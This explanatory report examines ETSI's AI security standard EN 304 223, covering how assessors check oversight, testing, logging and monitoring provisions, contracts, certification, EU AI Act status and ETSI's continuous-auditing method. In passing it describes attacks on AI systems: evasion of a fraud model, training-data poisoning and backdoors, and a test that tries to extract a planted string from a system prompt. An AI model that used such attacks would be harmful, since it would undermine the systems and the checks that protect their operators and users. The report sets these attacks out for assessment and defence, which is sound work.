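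Based on this finding, a retailer could ask the company to hide the exact scores, limit how many trial payments an account can submit, or compare each retailer's reports before the next retraining. If the retailer disagrees with the 5% limit, it could apply its own without paying for another test. Another assessor could repeat the attacks and check the numbers.

None of this would be possible if the report said only "conforms". If the assessor had used only random changes and had not tested for poisoning, the same system would have passed, meeting the 5% limit with zero successes in 300. A retailer who read "conforms" could not tell that the assessor had never tried the attacks that worked.

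## Using the recommendations that an assessor cannot enforce

Log analysis is one of the 23 provisions in EN 304 223 that use only "should", so an assessor who finds a company's logs unread can report this but can't fail the company for it. A customer can still require log analysis in a contract. It helps to know first what the 23 recommendations cover and how an assessor could check them.

### Human oversight

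Provision 5.1.4-1 recommends building in ways for people to oversee the system. In the implementation guide, ETSI matches the type of oversight to the risk. Staff can cancel a chatbot's appointment bookings afterwards, but an operator approves each personalised package before the chatbot offers it to a customer, because these offers carry higher legal and reputational risks. An assessor can check either arrangement by making a test copy of the chatbot act and then trying to stop it.

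Provision 5.1.4-2 is harder to check because it recommends making outputs "easy" for the responsible people to assess, and ETSI doesn't specify how easy. A company can still measure improvement. Suppose bank staff approve the chatbot's replies about disputed payments. The chatbot company mixes 20 wrong replies into a batch of 200, and the staff catch 12 of them. If they catch 18 of 20 after the company redesigns the screen to show the payment record beside each reply, the redesign has probably helped. ETSI suggests measuring reviewers' accuracy, though it calls this "nice to have" for a small organisation.

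Such a test may also help the company meet a requirement. If staff approval is one of its risk controls, 5.1.4-3 requires the company to verify the technical measures that support approval, and planting wrong replies is one way to do so.

The other two recommendations are simple to check. Under 5.1.4-4, Developers verify that the system contains the security controls the Data Custodian specified. If the bank specified that the company delete conversations after 90 days, the assessor can ask to see the company's check and then look for conversations older than 90 days. Under 5.1.4-5, Developers and System Operators tell End-users which uses they prohibit, so the assessor reads the terms of use.

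### Independent testers and what they look for

Provision 5.2.5-2.1 recommends independent security testers with relevant AI skills. An assessor can check most of this from the tester's contract, ownership and previous work. ETSI doesn't define "independent", so the parties have to agree whether another department of the same company counts. In the guide's examples, the chatbot builder hires accredited outside testers, while a small organisation with an open model recruits experts from its user community.

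Developers should also share their test findings with System Operators (5.2.5-3). The assessor can ask the bank for its copy and compare it with the chatbot company's original.

Two recommendations concern what a model's outputs give away. Under 5.2.5-4, Developers should evaluate whether outputs let people reverse engineer non-public parts of the model or its training data. One test is to put a random string in the system prompt of a test copy of the chatbot and try 500 ways of getting it to repeat the string. Under 5.2.5-4.1, Developers should evaluate whether outputs give people unintended influence over the system, as the exact fraud scores did for attackers in the earlier example.

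An assessor can easily check that the company carried out some evaluation, but has to use judgement to decide whether it was enough, because neither provision specifies which attacks to try or how many.

### Prompt logs, retesting and monitoring

Provision 5.2.4-3 recommends logging changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how the system works. The assessor can compare the log with the system's version history. Although the log is only recommended, a company with no record of its prompt changes may fail the audit trail requirement in 5.1.2-3, so the recommendation mainly extends record-keeping to the other configuration.

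Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends treating a major update as a new version and repeating the security tests. ETSI doesn't define "major", but the guide's examples include moving to a new major version of the underlying model and retraining on new datasets. Once the company writes down its own definition, the assessor only needs to compare the dates of major updates with the dates of the tests.

The three monitoring recommendations differ a good deal in difficulty:

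- **Log analysis (5.4.2-2).** The assessor can create an anomaly, such as 200 failed questions in an hour, and see whether anyone notices.
- **Internal states (5.4.2-3).** This means watching values inside the model, such as how much weight a fraud detector gives to a payment's location. A sudden drop could indicate tampering. The advice applies only where monitoring "could better enable" a company to address threats, which leaves the company a lot of discretion.
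- **Performance over time (5.4.2-4).** The assessor can ask for repeated measurements, but the number of test cases matters. Suppose the chatbot answers 95% of 500 random questions correctly in March and 90% of a fresh 500 in June. The margin of error on the difference is about 3 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 questions each time, the margin is about 7 points, and the company couldn't tell whether the chatbot had got worse.

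### The other ten recommendations

| Provision | Advice | What the assessor can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1-2.1 | Send staff news of threats through several channels | Recent bulletins and newsletters |
| 5.1.2-5.1 | Encourage staff to report security risks | The reporting procedure and past reports |
| 5.1.3-3 | Get assurance that outside parties can handle the AI risks they are responsible for | Each party's written assurance |
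| 5.1.3-4 | Keep reviewing the infrastructure according to risk appetite | Review dates and a statement of that appetite |
| 5.2.1-3.1 | Be able to restore a known good state | A trial restoration |
| 5.2.2-6 | Make cloud contracts support compliance | The contracts |
| 5.2.4-1.1 | Document data sources, limitations, guardrails and likely failures | The system documentation |
| 5.2.4-2.1 | Record the source and time of collection of public training data | A sample of the records |
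| 5.3.1-3 | Support End-users and Affected Entities after an incident, under a process agreed in contracts with End-users | Contract terms and incident records |
| 5.4.1-3 | Help System Operators evaluate model changes | Preview access or a choice of versions |

### Force and ease of checking

The next table sorts all 72 provisions by force and by ease of checking. Records and controls from the earlier list of requirements count as checkable, and the same test applies to the recommendations.

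| | Mostly checkable | Mainly a judgement without a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirement** | 41, such as publishing a vulnerability disclosure policy (5.2.2-4) | 8, such as withstanding attacks (5.1.2-2) |
| **Recommendation** | 18, such as logging prompt changes (5.2.4-3) | 5, such as making outputs easy to assess (5.1.4-2) |

The other four recommendations that need judgement are 5.1.3-4, 5.2.5-4, 5.2.5-4.1 and 5.4.2-3. By this count, 84% of the requirements and 78% of the recommendations are checkable. A stricter reader might add to this group the three recommendations that depend on the words "appropriate", "independent" and "major" (5.1.2-5.1, 5.2.5-2.1 and 5.4.1-2). That would leave 65% of the recommendations checkable, compared with 63% of the requirements on the stricter count given earlier.

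These provisions are therefore advisory for some reason other than being hard to check. An assessor could confirm a tester's independence in an afternoon but can't require it. Yet the assessor must decide whether a system can "withstand" attacks, with no criterion for doing so.

The UK government explained a few of its choices when it wrote the code. For example, it recommended rather than required that Developers share their system documentation (5.2.4-1) because some might find this complex. It gave no reason for leaving log analysis and performance monitoring as advice.

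### The implementation guide

A company that wants to follow a recommendation can look up examples in TR 104 128, ETSI's 74-page guide from May 2025. John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who co-leads a well-known list of the ten main risks for language model applications, wrote the original Kainos version, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). Officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft.

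The guide has an entry for every provision, which quotes the text, describes the threats and suggests measures for four scenarios:

- an organisation that builds a chatbot on another firm's language model
- a mid-size software company that trains and hosts a fraud detection model
- a technology company that develops a large model for text, audio and images and sells access to it
- a small organisation that develops a language model for specialised uses, such as legal work, and releases it openly.

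The whole entry for 5.2.4-3, on prompt logs, comes to the following:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Provision | The text of 5.2.4-3 |
| Threats | Without a log, changes are hard to trace, so unintended behaviour and unclear accountability become more likely |
| General measure | Record the date, user ID and a description of each change, and give System Operators and Data Custodians access |
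| Chatbot | Log changes to prompts and to the settings for connecting to the model. Alert administrators when someone modifies a critical prompt containing guardrails |
| Fraud detection | Log changes to the model's parameters and weights. Alert someone if they change outside the normal release process |
| Large model provider | As for fraud detection |
| Open model | Keep an open log of changes to prompts, weights and configuration, with contributors' IDs and times. Give stakeholders read-only access and enable alerts for critical changes |
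| References | The same five sources as for 5.2.4-2, including ETSI's data supply chain report |

ETSI puts methods for verifying conformity outside the guide's scope, but says the guide can inform test scenarios and test plans. An assessor could base a test on this entry by changing a guardrail in a test copy of the chatbot, looking for the three details in the log and asking the administrator whether the alert arrived. But the entry doesn't specify how quickly the alert should arrive, how long to keep the log or how many unlogged changes are too many, which the assessor would need to know to verify conformity.

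The guide also explains "regularly", which EN 304 223 leaves undefined. The interval can range from continuous, daily or weekly for high risks to quarterly or annual for lower ones. This explanation is only informative, but it gives an assessor some basis for questioning a training course that nobody has reviewed for three years.

A company should check the reasons behind an example before copying it. In the example for performance monitoring (5.4.2-4), the chatbot builder takes no action because it doesn't use customers' prompts for training. This overlooks that the provider may change the underlying model. Under the previous provision, ETSI suggests that user feedback and the share of conversations passed to staff can reveal that a chatbot is gradually getting worse. The bank's chatbot also learns from customer feedback, so the stated reason would not apply to it.

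### How advice becomes an obligation

The most direct route is a contract. The bank could include a clause like this:

> The supplier shall follow provisions 5.2.4-3, 5.4.1-2 and 5.4.2-2 of EN 304 223 V2.1.1 as if "should" read "shall". A major update means a change of base model, any retraining or a connection to a new system. Before each major update, the supplier shall repeat its latest security tests and send the results to the bank. The supplier shall review its logs at least once a week.

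The definition and the weekly interval matter as much as the change of verb, because without them the parties could still disagree about what the supplier must do. A supplier that ignored the clause would breach its contract but could truthfully claim to conform to EN 304 223. An assessor working for the bank should therefore report compliance with the contract separately from conformity to the standard.

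Some of ETSI's recommendations already suggest a role for contracts, including those on cloud services and incident support. Recommendation 5.1.2-7 is to ensure that outside providers follow the standard, which a company can do by writing the standard into the providers' contracts.

A procurement rule does the same for every supplier to a particular buyer, such as a government department. A certification scheme can make chosen recommendations a condition of its certificate. A regulator can refer to them in guidance, but they are then only as binding as that guidance. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), published by Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, has an appendix on AI and cyber security. But Ofgem presents the document as good practice and encourages the sector to adopt it, so a recommendation repeated there would still be advice.

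A search for cases from 2025 and 2026 turned up no contract, procurement rule, certification scheme or regulator's guidance that makes these recommendations binding, whether through EN 304 223, TS 104 223 or the UK code. Private contracts are rarely published, so some may well make them binding. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide (Long, Blythe and colleagues, 2026), still describes the UK code as voluntary.

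The closest evidence of use is DSIT's survey of AI security providers, in which 50% said they refer to the UK code and 48% to ETSI's standard when creating or selling services. Only 16% and 14%, respectively, said they refer to them when dealing with clients. These companies sell security, so the figures don't show how many AI developers follow either document. The survey began on 26 November 2025, twelve days before ETSI adopted the European Standard, so the earliest respondents can only have used the Technical Specification or a draft.

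Some people have asked for more binding uses of the code. One provider in the survey suggested requiring it in procurement, and a few respondents to the 2024 consultation wanted a certification scheme or a role for government purchasing. The UK government replied that it was working with colleagues on procurement and talking to the certification sector. It has gone further with another voluntary code, on cyber governance, naming legislation and public procurement requirements as options if few organisations adopt it, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

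### Whether testing and monitoring should have been required

Cost is one argument for leaving these provisions as advice. DSIT asked providers what one client typically pays per year for each of their main AI security services. Of 236 services, 37% cost £50,000 or more, compared with 7% of ordinary software security services. A firm with a turnover of £500,000 would spend a tenth of it on a £50,000 service.

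However, 35% of the AI services were free, and DSIT concluded from the range of prices that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations. That conclusion is too confident for this question, because the figures don't show whether the free services include independent testing or monitoring. In the 2024 consultation, 62% of the 65 organisations that answered a question about financial and other effects expected some, but very few gave figures, so it doesn't settle the question either.

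Another argument is that the methods are immature. DSIT found that no more than a handful of providers named the same service for deployment, maintenance and end of life, and many described bespoke or experimental monitoring. Requiring methods that nobody has agreed on could produce paperwork without improving security.

The main counterargument is that AI systems change after release. The bank's chatbot company retrains its model every few months, and a company that rents a model may receive changes it didn't ask for. Risk assessments only a year old may already be outdated, according to *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's account of a workshop on the UK code. ETSI acknowledges in EN 304 223 that AI systems remain at higher risk even after companies apply controls, which is a reason to monitor them in use.

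Making monitoring optional may also help keep the methods immature. In DSIT's survey, 71% of AI security providers said much higher demand from clients would encourage them to offer more services, and 51% said the same of legislation. Requiring monitoring would probably create some of that demand.

These arguments apply more strongly to some recommendations than to others. There is a strong case for recommending rather than requiring the monitoring of internal states, because the methods are experimental and a company that rents its model may have no access to those states. It is also reasonable only to recommend independent testers, since they could be expensive for a small firm.

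The case for recommending a practice instead of requiring it is much weaker for retesting and log analysis. Developers already have to test what they release, and System Operators already have to keep logs. ETSI could have required Developers to repeat their existing tests after a major update, and System Operators to review their logs at an interval they set themselves, such as monthly for a small firm or daily for a bank. An assessor could check both requirements by comparing dates.

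## Claiming conformity: who assesses, how long the result holds and its legal effect

EN 304 223 has no clause on who must check conformity or how a company should declare it. The chatbot company can therefore assess its own product and claim conformity without anyone's approval. How far a buyer can rely on that claim depends on who did the checking, what they examined and how much has changed since.

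### Who can make a claim today

| Who assessed the chatbot | What the company can truthfully say | What a buyer should keep in mind |
|---|---|---|
| The company itself | "We assessed our chatbot against EN 304 223 and found that it conforms" | Nobody independent has checked |
| The bank, as a customer | "The bank audited our chatbot and found that it conforms" | The bank assessed the chatbot for its own use |
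| An outside testing firm | "This firm assessed our chatbot and found that it conforms" | The buyer has to judge the firm's competence and methods |
| An accredited certifier | Nothing yet | A search turned up no accredited scheme for this standard |

For now, a customer's audit probably suits EN 304 223 best. The bank can decide how to judge words like "proportionate" and inspect support conversations that the company couldn't show to strangers. Before the standard was published, the AI Standards Hub also expected organisations to use it in procurement, supplier requirements and audits. But the bank's result doesn't transfer easily to other customers. An insurer that connects the same chatbot to medical claims gives it different data and permissions, so the insurer needs its own audit.

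The web page that sells the Slovenian edition of ETSI's standard has a "Get Certified" box, which doesn't show that a certification scheme exists, though buyers can easily think it does. The same box appears on the page for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2025), a technical report, which nobody can be certified against, so the box is evidently a standard feature of the site.

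Unaccredited certifiers can still sell certificates, so a buyer who sees the word "certified" should ask who issued the certificate, under which scheme, and which accreditation body, if any, supervises the issuer. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the company's management of information security, not the chatbot's conformity to ETSI's standard.

### What an accreditation body would need first

No body can accredit an assessor for "AI security" in general, because accreditation covers a specific kind of work that someone has to define first. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), all from the German accreditation body DAkkS, describe the four main standards for assessors in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. The last column of the table applies these standards to the chatbot.

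| Standard | Type of assessor | Possible task |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Measure how often attacks succeed |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Inspect the chatbot's permissions on the bank's systems |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Auditors and certifiers of management systems | Audit staff training and incident planning |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Certify the chatbot against the whole standard |

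ISO/IEC 17065 looks like the best fit for EN 304 223. The European association of accreditation bodies prefers it for the AI Act's third-party procedure because that procedure covers both technical documentation and the provider's quality management. EN 304 223 also combines organisational requirements, such as staff training, with technical ones, such as controls on an API. Jacobs and colleagues point out that accreditation to ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone doesn't show competence to assess technical systems, and that inspection bodies lack the competence to assess quality management.

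The scheme would also need test methods, pass criteria and rules for repeat visits. EN 304 223 supplies none of these, though the planned TS 104 216 may supply some. In TS 104 008, its specification on continuous auditing, ETSI sets six conditions that a source document has to meet before anyone can audit against it continuously:

- people can translate it into practical steps
- it covers the essential aspects of its subject
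- its field recognises it
- it has clear terms of use
- it provides measurable parameters, or an assessor can derive some
- an auditor can check its content continuously.

EN 304 223 does well on recognition and coverage. It is weak on measurement because eight of its 49 requirements depend mainly on judgements for which it gives no criteria. A scheme owner would have to write the missing criteria. If two certifiers wrote different ones, their certificates would look alike but mean different things.

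### Status in EU law

A European Standard such as EN 304 223 becomes a harmonised standard only if the European Commission has requested it and it is cited in the Official Journal. The Commission sent its AI Act request to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, is writing the standards and has a working group on security. In May, ETSI (2025) wrote in TR 104 065, its gap analysis of the AI Act, that its AI committee had raised no work items to address the request.

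EN 304 223 appeared seven months later. The Estonian catalogue entry for the standard gives "None" under related directives or regulations, so it lists no link to the AI Act or to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. A national catalogue can be out of date, so a company that needs certainty should check the Official Journal.

The missing citation matters most for some biometric systems. Jacobs and colleagues explain that under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk biometric system can assess it internally only if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise the provider has to involve a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has appointed. So a company selling software that identifies people from camera footage can't avoid using a notified body just by following EN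 304 223.

A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants assesses the program internally, whether or not it uses a harmonised standard. Complying with a harmonised standard would still give the program a presumption of conformity. With EN 304 223, the company has to argue that the program conforms to each requirement.

ETSI is more optimistic about its own documents, writing in TR 104 065 that Article 15 of the Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, "may be met" by the AI committee's reports and specifications. Cadzow (2025), in *A view from ETSI TC SAI*, told a workshop that TS 104 223 and ETSI's other work map to most of the Act's requirements. But a mapping shows only that two texts deal with the same subject. The mitigation report, which ETSI lists under Article 15, contains no requirements, and EN 304 223 sets no level of accuracy.

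The evidence gathered for EN 304 223 can still be useful under the Act. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and provision 5.4.2-1 requires System Operators to log system and user actions. A company could use the same logs for both, after checking that they contain everything the Act requires. ETSI also sees no obstacle to JTC 21 citing its specifications. If a harmonised standard cited provisions from them, those provisions could gain legal weight through that standard.

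### The new dates for high-risk systems

Companies have more time than the original Act gave them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Another law firm gives the new dates for high-risk obligations in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*:

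- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as biometrics, employment and education
- **2 August 2028** for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was that companies needed the standards first. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, had already found that work on AI Act standards was going more slowly than participants expected. A company can use EN 304 223 in the meantime, but will probably have to compare its evidence with the harmonised standard once that standard exists.

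Jacobs and colleagues warn that even after a formal assessment under the Act, the CE mark a provider needs to sell a regulated product in the EU does not protect the provider against product liability. A voluntary declaration under EN 304 223 does not provide that protection either.

### The position in the UK

The UK code is voluntary. When the code came out in January 2025, the UK government's *World-leading AI cyber security standard to protect digital economy* gave no deadline for the promised update to match ETSI's versions. An update would probably change the numbering and little else, so a company that claims to follow the code should give the date of the text it used.

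The same announcement mentioned a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as a separate measure but contained no plan to make the code binding. A British company can therefore ignore both the code and EN 304 223 unless a contract or another law requires something similar.

### Why a result goes out of date

The fraud detection company's test report from May describes version 16 of its model. The company retrains every month, so by mid-June its customers are using a model that the assessor never saw. The new version may be more or less resistant to attacks, and it may contain a backdoor introduced through the latest training data.

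Results for some provisions stay valid longer than results for others. Retraining a model doesn't affect the evidence that the company trained its programmers, but it immediately makes an evasion test result out of date. Changing the blocking threshold can do the same. A result can also go out of date without any change to the system, if someone publishes a better attack.

Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single examination is inconclusive for systems that keep learning or whose workings are hard to inspect. They think an assessor also has to examine how the organisation handles changes and unexpected events, and return later to see whether it follows its own procedures. EN 304 223 partly supports the first task, since many of its requirements concern procedures and records, but it has no rule about repeat assessments.

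The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to ETSI, the Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. If the provider of a high-risk system described monthly retraining in that assessment, the retrained versions might not need a new assessment under the Act. Earlier attack test results could still be wrong for them, so a contract should name retraining as a reason to repeat the tests.

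### How continuous auditing works

TS 104 008 is ETSI's answer to this problem. ETSI acknowledges that the AI Act does not require the method, but presents it as a way to help meet the Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems after sale. That duty remains after the 2026 amendment, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, and the Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

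In ETSI's method, the company first collects the requirements that apply to its system. It identifies the risks behind each one and writes a narrower requirement that a program can measure. For each measurement, it specifies the unit, the threshold, the frequency and how long to keep the evidence. It stores all this in a file that people and software can read. At the chosen intervals, and whenever the company deploys a new model, the software gathers evidence, compares the results with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status.

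ETSI's first example is an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. Its answers and logs must contain no readable personal data. Every week, and after each deployment, a program scans logs and sampled outputs for names, e-mail addresses and telephone numbers. The threshold is 0.5% of items. In the sample report, the program finds personal data in 0.3% of items, and the status is "conformant".

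The measured version is weaker than the requirement, which allows no personal data. ETSI's reason is that detection tools raise false alarms, so a threshold of zero is often impractical. But the tools also miss leaks. If the assistant produces 20,000 items a week, 0.3% is 60 items. If all 60 are real and the scanner catches only half of the leaks, the true number is 120, or 0.6%, which exceeds the threshold. ETSI requires companies to document such uncertainty, including that of any AI in the testing tool. ETSI's own example uses an AI model to find names but gives no error rate.

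The second example has the opposite result. A model forecasts sales for an online shop, and a program checks every day whether recent data still resemble the training data. It uses the Population Stability Index:

PSI = Σ (r − t) × ln(r / t)

Here t is a group's share of the training data and r is its share of recent data. Suppose half of the sales in the training data were summer clothes and half were winter clothes, but three quarters of recent sales are summer clothes. Then

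PSI = 0.25 × ln(0.75 / 0.5) − 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.5) ≈ 0.10 + 0.17 = 0.27

ETSI's sample report has the same value, 0.27, which is above the limit of 0.20. The status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has eight days to retrain the model on recent data. A check like this is good at finding broad changes, but it would almost certainly miss the earlier attack on the fraud company, in which 230 poisoned payments made up about 0.01% of the data.

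ETSI describes three ways to use the results. The company can record its own status, give an outside assessor access to the report and evidence, or send an accredited certification body a continuous feed. The feed would support a "living certificate" that software could renew or revoke. ETSI makes the company liable for the integrity of the evidence and the certifier for applying the rules correctly. The certifier sees only what the company's interface sends, so it should sometimes run the tests itself on the live system.

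The method also allows one assessment to use the results of another. For example, the chatbot company's software could request the current status from the base model's publisher and include it in its own report. This works only if the publisher runs such an assessment, which EN 304 223 does not require.

Two features of the method call for caution. The company leads in choosing the metrics and thresholds, although an outside assessor can verify them. ETSI also says the assessment excludes any risk the company accepts. For EN 304 223, this exclusion must not remove a requirement. A company that accepts the risk of keeping no logs, for example, still breaches 5.4.2-1.

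### The method applied to two provisions

The table applies the method to two requirements. The example for releasing hashes is the publisher of the chatbot's base model, and the example for withstanding attacks is the fraud detection company. The frequencies are invented.

| | Release hashes (5.2.4-1.2) | Withstand attacks (5.1.2-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Share of downloadable files with a matching published hash | Share of 300 blocked frauds that get through after guided changes |
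| Threshold | 100%, which follows from the provision | 5%, which the parties agreed |
| Frequency | Every hour and at each release | At each retraining |
| Evidence | File names, hashes and times | Model version, attack program, altered payments and scores |
| Main uncertainty | Whether the list of files is complete | The choice of attack and the sample of frauds |

The provision on hashes suits the method well. Suppose the publisher offers 34 files with hashes, then adds a settings file without one. At the next check, 34 of 35 files match, or 97%, and the status changes within the hour. An annual audit might not find the fault for months. A person still has to decide whether the hashes are stored safely away from the files, but needs to look again only when the publisher changes its website.

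EN 304 223 gives no measure for the provision on withstanding attacks, so the program uses the measure that the parties chose instead. If the program simply compared the result with the limit, it would report a pass for the earlier result of 12 frauds in 300, which an assessor would call inconclusive. The company should therefore set the program to compare the upper end of the interval with the limit.

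Automation also makes it easy to repeat a test until it passes. If 6% of altered frauds would get through in the long run, more than a quarter of tests would still show 5% or less by chance. A company that ran five tests on fresh samples and reported the best would have about an 80% chance of passing. ETSI requires companies to store every result, which helps as long as the assessor also reads the failures.

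The harder problem is that the attack program stays the same while attackers change their methods. The company may train its model, even unintentionally, to resist that one program. The program's success rate would then fall from month to month without the system becoming much safer against other attacks. Skilled testers would have to design new attacks from time to time, and a person would have to judge whether the results count as "withstanding" them.

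Most of the other requirements call for records. Software can check that a threat analysis exists and is newer than the latest change to the system prompt, but it can't reliably assess the quality of the analysis.

### What an honest conformity statement names

For the public result of a continuous audit, ETSI asks for the system's identity, the provider's name and address, a statement of conformity and the standards used. That is too little for EN 304 223, because a reader also needs to know what the assessor left out and how they interpreted the vague provisions. Suppose the chatbot company has now restricted access to the bank's support conversations, passed a new test and met every other requirement that applies. Its statement could contain the following:

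| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Standard | EN 304 223 V2.1.1, December 2025 |
| System and version | Chatbot 7.3, with the hash of its weights and the date of its system prompt |
| Scope | Model, system prompt, help pages, feedback data and the connection to the bank's website |
| Roles | The company is Developer, System Operator and Data Custodian for customer feedback |
| Exclusions | 5.2.4-1.2 does not apply because nobody receives a copy of the model; 5.5.1-2 is not yet triggered; the assessor did not examine how the publisher trained the base model |
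| Assessor | The bank's security team, which is independent of the company but not accredited |
| Yardsticks | The bank's rule for customer records; at least 14 days to copy the model through the API |
| Evidence | A list of documents and tests for each provision, which customers can read under a confidentiality agreement |
| Dates | Tested from 2 to 13 November 2026; valid until the next retraining, and no later than 13 February 2027 |

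The row on exclusions needs the closest reading. If a company left the help pages outside the boundary, its statement could be true but of little use to the bank.

The evidence may also be one-sided. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025), a framework for checking compliance with the AI Act, sorts verification by method (controls or testing) and by target (data, model, processes or final product). If all of a company's evidence falls under controls on processes, a buyer can see that the evidence includes no tests of the model.

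A company that fails one applicable requirement of EN 304 223 can't claim conformity with it. The standard has no equivalent of the "partially compliant" status in TS 104 008. The company can still publish a list of the provisions it meets and the ones it doesn't. This is more useful to a buyer than a claim to be "aligned with EN 304 223", a phrase the standard doesn't define.

The company should also say when a statement stops applying. If it retrains the chatbot on 1 December, it should withdraw the November statement that day or mark it clearly as applying only to version 7.3.
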